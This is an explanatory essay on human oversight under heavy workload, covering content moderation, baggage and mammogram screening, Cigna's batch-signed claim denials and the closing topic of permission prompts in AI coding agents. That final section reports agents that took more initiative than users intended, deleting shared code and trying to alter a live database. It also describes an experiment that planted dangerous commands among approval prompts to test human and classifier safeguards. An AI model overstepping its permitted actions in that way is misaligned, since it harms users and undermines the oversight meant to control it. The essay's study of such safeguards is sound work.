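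The standard would have to stay fixed during the test. The measured share of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributes to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. A similar change in training or workflow mid-study could look like a change in moderators' accuracy.

### Fewer posts, but harder ones

By June 2026, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The company reportedly planned to raise this to more than 90% for some formats by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok is also replacing moderators with AI.

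The German research institute HIIG points out that, in theory, this leaves people more time for difficult decisions. Whether it does depends on how many people remain. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

Suppose a queue of 1,000 posts contains 800 clear ones, which take 10 seconds each, and 200 borderline ones, which take a minute each. If AI takes over 700 of the clear posts, the queue shrinks by 70% but the work by only 35%. A platform that then halved its staff would give each remaining moderator 30% more work. If the borderline posts were as contested as the football comment, a careful moderator's average audit score would also fall from 90% to 68%, even though nobody's judgement had got worse.

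Facebook's 2025 removals suggest that human moderators already receive a harder mix of posts than software does. But the removals don't show how many posts each moderator handles, or whether the mix has become harder since language models took over more of the work.

Meta says that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees say the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both could be true if AI does better than people on the many clear posts and worse on the contested ones. Meta's statement doesn't say who decided which answers were mistakes, and this matters most for the contested posts.

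AI could also help platforms set more realistic quotas. *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (2025) asked people and AI models to choose which of two invented posts a moderator should deal with first. People took longer on the choices where the models used more reasoning. A platform could use the amount of reasoning to allow more time for difficult posts, though the result concerns how long people took, not how well they chose.

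## Searching for rare targets in baggage and mammograms

Airport screeners and radiologists make judgments that have a definite right answer. A bag either contains a gun or doesn't, and a biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer, so researchers can measure catch rates directly instead of comparing reviewers' opinions. Targets are also rare in both jobs. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

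### Misses rise as targets become rarer

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

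A 30% miss rate is lower than the threshold formula gives. If misses and false alarms were equally common at the 50% base rate, and equally harmful, volunteers using the best threshold for a 1% base rate would miss just over half of the tools. Like people in other laboratory studies, the volunteers seem to have moved their threshold only part of the way toward the best one.

Haste could also explain the misses. People who answer "no" 99 times in a row may press the button before they have finished looking, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that this habit accounts for the effect in some circumstances. Wolfe and Van Wert tested the idea by putting targets in 98% of simulated bags. According to their abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), false alarms rose but people did not answer "yes" any faster. If repetition alone made people hasty, those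 answers should have become faster too.

When targets are rare, false alarms usually fall along with hits, which suggests that searchers adopt a stricter threshold rather than lose sensitivity (d′) (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). They also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and eye-tracking research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that they look at fewer objects in each picture. A searcher can therefore miss a gun by never looking at it, or by looking at it and deciding it is something else.

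Neither slowing people down nor having two people search together helped in seven experiments that Wolfe and colleagues ran in 2007, although slowing down ought to reduce the first kind of miss. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that raised detection was to mix in bursts of common targets and tell people whether their answers were right. This also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold would. Effort may still play some part, since the 2025 paper on motivation found that the effect of rarity shrank when people were more motivated.

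### Professional screeners and radiologists

The volunteers had little training and nothing at stake, so professionals might have done better. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of X-rayed bags, with weapons rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected more weapons in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Either practice or a lowered threshold that takes time to rise again would produce this result. A comparison group that never saw the weapon-rich set could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

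Over nine months, another team slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of an urban hospital. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half of the women had cancer, and missed 12%.

One of the researchers suggested in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may cause about half of the cancers missed in screening. The comparison cannot establish that share, because the stakes changed along with the base rate. False alarms in the test session did not send healthy women for more tests, so radiologists had less reason to be cautious about flagging a case. The cases were also chosen for the study and do not represent the hospital's usual mix.

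Professionals do seem susceptible, then, although the size of the effect in daily work is uncertain. The effect is also different from fatigue. Targets are equally rare throughout a shift, so rarity alone does not explain why detection might decline during it. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of working screeners whose catch rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high, then fell increasingly fast.

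### A trial of reading order

In England, two readers examine every screening mammogram. They work through batches of mammograms from about 35 women, usually in the same order. If detection declined during a batch, both readers would be at their worst for the same women. If one of them worked in reverse order, a fresher reader would see those women's mammograms.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this in 46 screening centres for a year. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. Both readers worked backwards through some of the same-order batches, so a reader going backwards could not tell which group the batch was in. The 360 readers were radiologists, specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians. When the two readers disagreed,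 a third reader or a group decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

| | Same order | Opposite order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 597,505 | 596,642 | |
| Cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Recalled for tests | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

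Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The team designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women (0.05 percentage points), and the confidence interval excludes a gain that large.

In most centres, second readers could look up the first reader's decision, and copying it could have hidden a decline. The result was the same in the 16 centres where the software was designed to hide that decision. Staff did not follow the assigned procedure for 13% of women in the opposite-order group, which would have slightly diluted any benefit.

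Following the first reader through each batch gives more direct evidence. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost identical for the first and fortieth woman (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048), while the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Readers were raising fewer false alarms without finding noticeably fewer cancers.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which might be too short for fatigue to appear. But many readers go through several batches in a row. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's data to follow readers for up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. It also counted cancers that caused symptoms within three years of screening, to measure misses better. The catch rate did not change significantly. After adjustment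 for the women's age and screening history, recalls fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

Their estimate does not rule out a small decline. For every five extra women, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 women, the interval runs from a 21% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. Over 100 women, the central estimate is a fall of about 4%.

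A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found something close to this. Radiologists detected 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases than in their first 10, a statistically significant decline, while false alarms fell by 19%. There were about 50 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed, so whether the change is an improvement depends on how one weighs missed cancers against unnecessary recalls.

The Norwegian study did not control the order of cases, so the women read later may have been less likely to have cancer. The English team could check for this because its two readers had read many batches in opposite orders. Recalls fell for both readers as they worked through a batch, so differences between the women cannot explain that decline.

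### Why trained readers might not decline

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the change to a stricter threshold rather than poorer discrimination, since d′ did not fall. English readers start with a low threshold and recall women with minimal signs of cancer. About four in five of the women recalled in the trial did not have cancer, so when a reader becomes stricter, the first cases they stop recalling are nearly all harmless. The same shift might cause a reader who started with a stricter threshold to miss more cancers, which could explain part of the difference from Norway.

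Unlike the signals in classic vigilance experiments, a mammogram also stays on the screen until the reader moves on. In Mackworth's experiment, the signal was a brief jump of a clock hand, so a short lapse in attention was enough to miss it.

Readers can also choose when to rest. This probably protects patients, because a reader who feels tired can stop before making mistakes, but it also means the 2024 analysis could not show what would have happened if readers had been made to continue. The analysis found the same fall in recalls at every session length, so a mixture of fast and slow readers did not cause the fall.

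Studies of baggage screening suggest that control over the work affects detection. In research that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, detection declined over time when bags arrived quickly but declined little, if at all, at low or medium rates. In another comparison, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could stop when they liked caught as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. European rules nevertheless require screeners to take a break from the images every 20 to 30 minutes.

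Experience and motivation may also help. English readers examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and their centres audit the results. The trial did not vary these conditions, so it can't show which prevented a decline. A reviewer who must answer at a machine's pace, without rest or feedback, has few of the same protections.

### Planted threats in baggage scans

Airports measure screeners' catch rates with a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added picture. The catch rate is the share of planted threats for which the screener pressed the button.

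Airports usually plant images of threats in the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They studied 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport, where the rate was 2.9%. Real bombs are so rare that nearly every bomb a screener sees is a planted image.

Planting threats therefore makes screeners more suspicious, which would distort an occasional test. But at an airport that plants threats all the time, screeners always work at the higher base rate, and their suspicion should help them catch real weapons too. A base rate of 2.9% is still low, though. In the 2005 experiment, volunteers missed 16% of tools even when a tenth of the pictures contained one.

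The extra suspicion may also be limited to the kinds of threat that airports plant. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes experiments in which people searched for two rare targets, the letters T and O. Planting known targets and giving feedback reduced misses, but the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter was planted. Similarly, players of a mobile game about airport screening found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This may be partly because players had less practice at recognising the rarest items. Either way, a screener who sees planted pistols every day could still miss an unusual bomb.

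Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' performance on planted images predicts their performance on real objects, using nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a covert item. Screeners caught 79% of the covert items overall, a lower rate than for planted images.

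One reason for the gap is that some planted threats are too easy to spot. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners judged 600 planted images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything else, which made it easier to spot. Removing this flaw would have lowered the overall catch rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out the simple bags lowered it by about ten points, and a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag.

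Planted images are also less useful for judging individuals than for comparing groups. In the first half-year of the airport data, about 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 would have taken 324 images per screener, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. Screeners' catch rates had become more alike as they rose. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored pictures.

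The airport's system did not record usable data on false alarms. Many of the bags that screeners rejected contained large bottles of liquid or other forbidden items, so rejecting a bag without a planted threat was often correct. Without a false-alarm rate, the airport can't tell whether a screener who catches more planted threats is better at recognizing them or just more willing to reject bags.

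Buser and colleagues warn that the feedback can mislead screeners, who may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when told it contains no planted threat. They therefore recommend keeping covert tests, which also cover hand searches and pat-downs. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each scan.

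### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

Another approach is to reduce how much people have to read. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for cancer risk. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

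Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The rest were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI had cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in interim results, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. If ordinary screening takes two readings per woman, this cut leaves about 1.1 per woman, so about one woman in eight had a second reading.

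Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer appearing later. For every 100 cancers in the ordinary group, radiologists found about 74 at screening and 26 emerged later. If the groups had been the same size, the AI group would have had about 95 found at screening and 23 later. Some of the 21 extra cancers found at screening would probably have appeared after the follow-up ended, and finding those early could help, but others might never have caused harm.

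The trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can nearly halve human reading without catching fewer cancers, but it doesn't show that radiologists read better because they had less to do. The software acted as a second detector as well as removing readings, and its marks could have raised the catch rate even if the workload had stayed the same. Also, if the same radiologists read scans from both groups, they were equally tired for both.

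Sorting the scans by risk also changes the base rate in each group. Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software puts 4 of them among the 100 highest scores. Cancer is then present in 4% of the scans that two radiologists read, but in only about 0.1% of those that one radiologist reads. The 2005 experiment suggests that the single reader would be more likely to miss the remaining cancer, and seeing a low score could add automation bias. The overall detection rate can still rise, because two radiologists read the scans that contain most of the cancers.

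The trial could have measured how much of the gain came from the software's advice by adding a third group, in which the software decided how many radiologists read each scan but the radiologists did not see its scores or marks.

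## Mass sign-off of insurance denials and the legal duty of human review

Radiologists in the Swedish trial looked at every scan, even those the software scored as low-risk. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, could reportedly reject a patient's claim without opening the file. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organizations, described the practice in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

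Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In these reviews, each query is a proposed denial, the reviewer is a company doctor called a medical director, and the harmful items are denials of claims the insurer should have paid.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Cigna used to pay many cheap claims because rejecting one required a nurse to screen it and a medical director to review it, which could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, then a Cigna executive, and his team wrote a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which the company would accept each one. They called it PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis.

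After a patient had received treatment, software checked the procedure and diagnosis on the claim against a list of accepted pairs. If the pair was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial, and a medical director signed the denials electronically in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It attributes the average to company documents but does not explain how it was calculated. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a Cigna spreadsheet that gave each type of task a "handle time". Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took to decide, while Debby Day, a former medical director, said it was the most they were supposed to take. The article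 does not say whether the 1.2 seconds was a handle time. If it was, it could be a target rather than a measurement.

The number of denials supports much the same conclusion without relying on that average. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours every weekday would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster, and that no denial stopped a patient from getting care because the review took place after the care was given. The company also said that most patients pay nothing extra when PxDx denies a claim, in a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025).

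A company presentation from 2014 shows that Cigna expected PxDx to produce new denials, in addition to any gains from faster payments and cheaper denials. Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it.

### Whether this was fatigue

Cigna could forecast those denials before any doctor had seen the claims, which suggests that it expected doctors to sign nearly all of them. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases. If, as former employees said, the medical directors saw no patient records, their only evidence was the mismatch that had put the claim in the batch, and rest or a shorter queue would not have helped them tell right denials from wrong ones. Automation bias is the closest match among the usual causes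 of poor answers, but it applies to reviewers who could have checked, and this process was designed for doctors to sign without checking.

The medical judgement went into the list instead. A good list might be right more often than a hurried doctor, and neither Cigna nor the reporters published an error rate. But the list could fail, as when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The second doctor had cited the records, so opening the file does not guarantee a good decision either.

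Other reviews at Cigna look more like cases of overload. Day judged requests for advance approval of treatment, using files that nurses had prepared. The handle time for each request was four minutes. Rucker and Armstrong found that they could reproduce most doctors' scores on the spreadsheet by multiplying each doctor's cases by their handle times and dividing by the hours worked. Cigna told Day to reach 70% or risk losing her job. By that formula, a doctor would score 70% by deciding 84 four-minute requests in eight hours.

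Day said some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording for a denial, a habit known as "click and close". Cigna replied that it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp, that the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate, and that approving claims would be quicker than denying them. If Day is right, more time per case could have improved these answers, but it would not have helped with a PxDx batch unless the doctors also had the files.

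### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna (2024) argued in its motion to dismiss that PxDx only checks whether a patient's plan covers a treatment, and that Cigna's doctors make the decisions because they use the system. In a later filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The patients say their plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity.

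The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of the plans in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plans' plain language. He assumed the patients' allegations were true, as American courts do at this stage, so he did not find that Cigna had worked this way. He allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to go forward, but three of the six patients could not pursue them because Cigna gave evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases and they offered no evidence to the contrary.

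By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under its proposed schedule, the patients would ask by 29 October to represent everyone affected, and Cigna would respond in January 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, so it has not yet decided whether PxDx was lawful.

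### What the law counts as human review

European data-protection law addresses the defence that a person was involved in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. These exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, such as a diagnosis on a claim.

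A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign whatever the software proposes. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities wrote that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

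If PxDx works as former employees describe, it would not meet the guidelines, because a doctor who doesn't see a patient's file cannot consider the data in it. It would be harder to decide whether a doctor who opened the file and had ten seconds to read it met the guidelines, because they set no minimum time.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about design. It requires companies that build high-risk systems to make it possible for overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, though awareness does not necessarily prevent the bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly answers Hallsworth's objection about skills, but neither article limits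 how many decisions one person may oversee.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Even then, they might not cover a European version of PxDx. For private health insurance, the Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing but not claims handling. The Act is also not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and Cigna's list appears to work that way.

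California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, fits the case much better. It covers any "algorithm, or other software tool" that insurers use to review medical necessity, so Cigna could not avoid it by disputing the word "algorithm". Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional, not software, may deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The Cigna lawsuit relies on an older California rule, which specifies who must decide but not what they must consider. The new law still sets no minimum time or accuracy, and it generally does not apply to health plans in which employers pay their staff's medical claims themselves, because federal law shields those plans from state insurance rules.

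### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that such laws can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, but his reasoning applies to insurers too:

1. Policymakers know that algorithms make mistakes in important decisions, and they respond by requiring a person to oversee them.
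2. This protects people only if the overseer can recognise the algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
3. Experiments show that people do this badly. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and improve little when they receive explanations of the output.
4. Many mistakes therefore survive the oversight.
5. The overseer's presence nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe enough to use, and shifts blame from those who built or bought it to the person who signed.

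Green concludes that requiring oversight can legitimize a flawed algorithm without correcting it. He would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm.

Cigna's history supports the fifth premise. A former official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that colleagues thought it might be in "a legal gray zone", but the legal department approved it. The system then ran for more than a decade, and Cigna still cited its doctors' role as a defence in court.

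The third premise is too broad. Some reviewers do well, such as the English mammogram readers, whose catch rate did not change significantly over 200 women. Day also described catching errors that software would struggle to notice. In one case, a nurse had recommended denying an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary when the injury was to the patient's hip. Day's examples show what a reviewer with the file and enough time can catch, though not how many errors she missed. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence about each form of oversight rather than a ban on all of them.

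A duty of human review can expose a flawed system as well as protect it. The patients' main claim survived Cigna's motion because they had been promised a doctor's decision. Without that promise, they would have had to show that the denials were wrong. The judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment. But the patients learned of the system largely because somebody leaked documents to reporters, and a duty of review gives much weaker protection if nobody checks how the reviewers work.

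### Tests a regulator could apply

Time per case is the easiest check, because software already records it. The California judge relied on the alleged 1.2 seconds when he wrote that doctors working at that speed could not oversee the algorithm. Time per case can also be estimated from caseloads. ProPublica cites testimony that one medical director at Aetna, another insurer, could rule on 10,000 cases a year, or about 11 minutes per case in a working year of 1,800 hours. Timing can rule out a proper review but cannot confirm one, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. Some simple claims may also need only a few seconds.

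Regulators could also look at how often appeals reverse denials, but this would miss most wrong denials because few patients appeal. Cigna expected patients to appeal 5% of PxDx denials. Suppose that 10% of 300,000 denials are wrong, that patients are equally likely to appeal right and wrong denials, and that every appeal of a wrong denial succeeds. At the 5% rate, appeals would reverse 1,500 denials, or 0.5% of the total, although 30,000 were wrong. Across the industry, patients appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to PBS News Hour. At that rate, appeals would reverse only 60 of the 30,000 wrong denials.

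Dividing reversals by appeals would give the right answer in this example, 10%, but only because of the assumption about who appeals. In practice, patients with large bills or strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The first appeal may also uphold a mistaken denial, as it did with the vitamin D test.

A regulator could measure the catch rate directly by inserting proposed denials that are plainly wrong to anyone who reads the file and counting how many the doctor stops. Even a small test could expose rubber-stamping, because a doctor who catches half of such errors would miss all ten out of ten only about once in a thousand tries. The test should also include correct denials, to count false alarms. As with planted threats in baggage scans, doctors might recognise the test cases, or catch the plain errors but miss subtler ones.

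None of these tests measures how often the list itself is wrong. To measure that, independent doctors would have to re-grade a random sample of real denials with access to the files. If about 10% were wrong, 300 cases would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points.

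## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested people who approve a coding agent's commands by planting dangerous ones among them. The reviewers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while an automated classifier stopped nearly nine in ten. Anthropic now uses the classifier by default in its own agent, Claude Code, so new sessions usually start without requiring users to approve each action.

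### When an agent asks and what the developer sees

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks on a developer's computer. To fix a bug, it may search the project, change several files, run the tests and try again if they fail. It does much of this through shell commands, typed instructions that can also delete files, install software or send data over the internet. One session can involve hundreds of actions.

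AI coding agents often ask developers for permission before acting. The harmful requests are those the developer would refuse if they understood them. Anthropic's log of its own incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another that tried to alter a live database. Both agents took more initiative than the user intended, and neither was under attack.

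Agents differ in when they ask. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six of them. By default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before changing a file in the project, while Codex, Cursor and OpenCode do not. Developers can usually adjust this. Claude Code has six permission modes, and these four show the range, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*:

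| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run simple file commands |
| Auto | Nearly everything, subject to automated checks |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without those checks |

In a fifth mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan before changing anything. Developers can also write rules that allow or block particular commands in advance.

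A typical prompt shows the command and lets the developer run it once, run it and skip future prompts for similar commands, or refuse. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a short script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the result. The script would change only one word, but the developer had to work that out from the code. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run a setup file, for example, doesn't show what the file contains.

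According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts show a raw command on one line, the format that gives people the least information. People get more information from plans and from diffs, which show the old and new versions of a file together.

### What users approve and reject

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic does not explain the increase. It infers from the 97% that many users click through by reflex, but careful users would approve about as many if almost all the requests were safe.

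The 97% also excludes actions that needed no approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, with prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This gap suggests that people treat the two differently, but it doesn't show that they should refuse more commands. Plans are easier to read than commands, and unwanted plans are probably much more common than dangerous commands. A developer may also reject a sound plan to get a different approach.

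Developers' own accounts suggest that many approvals are careless. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that was not significant. Checking an agent's code and checking its actions therefore seem to be separate habits. Code review also happens after commands have run, too late to prevent a deletion.

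Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful with several of the riskiest types of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords. The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample and did not test whether scrutiny falls as requests accumulate.

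*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, rather than trust. This matters if a tool uses past approvals to infer what the user wants. A developer who approved a command twenty times without reading it has not shown that the agent should run it without asking.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

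The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
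|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person had also checked the commands that the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. People refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so some commands seem to have been hard for both to judge.

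The opposite arrangement, in which the classifier merely refers suspicious commands to a person, could have been much worse. If the person had seen the same ordinary prompt, 800 of the 937 commands would have gone through. A prompt that explained the classifier's objection might have done better, but the experiment did not include one.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is a large relative decline, but it accounts for few of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had caught dangerous commands at the early rate, they would still have missed about 874, compared with the actual 910.

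Most misses also happened before any heavy load. If catch rates never exceeded 17% at any stage, the overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 28% of testers saw the dangerous command after 50 or more prompts. At least two-thirds of the misses must therefore have come earlier.

Fatigue during the session cannot explain those early misses. The testers may have picked up a habit of clicking "yes" in other software, expected every command to be safe, or not understood what they read. Some may never have intended to check. Shorter sessions would do little about these causes.

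Even the later decline may not be due to fatigue. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show each command. If testers who clicked fastest received the most prompts, careless people would be overrepresented in the late group. A long run of harmless prompts could also have shifted testers' threshold, and Anthropic does not report the false-alarm rate needed to distinguish this from a fall in d′.

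### How far the experiment generalizes

With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% has a sampling error of only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger problem, because testers had nothing of their own to lose if a command destroyed the project, while stopping to investigate could delay the work they were hired to do. The threshold formula implies that someone with those stakes should approve almost everything. The classifier has no incentive to finish early, so the experiment may exaggerate its advantage over developers who are protecting their own work.

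The testers could also have looked better than ordinary users because they knew they were being evaluated, and because a dangerous command that replaces a routine one may look out of place. Anthropic observes that in real use, an overeager agent's action can look like reasonable problem-solving taken too far.

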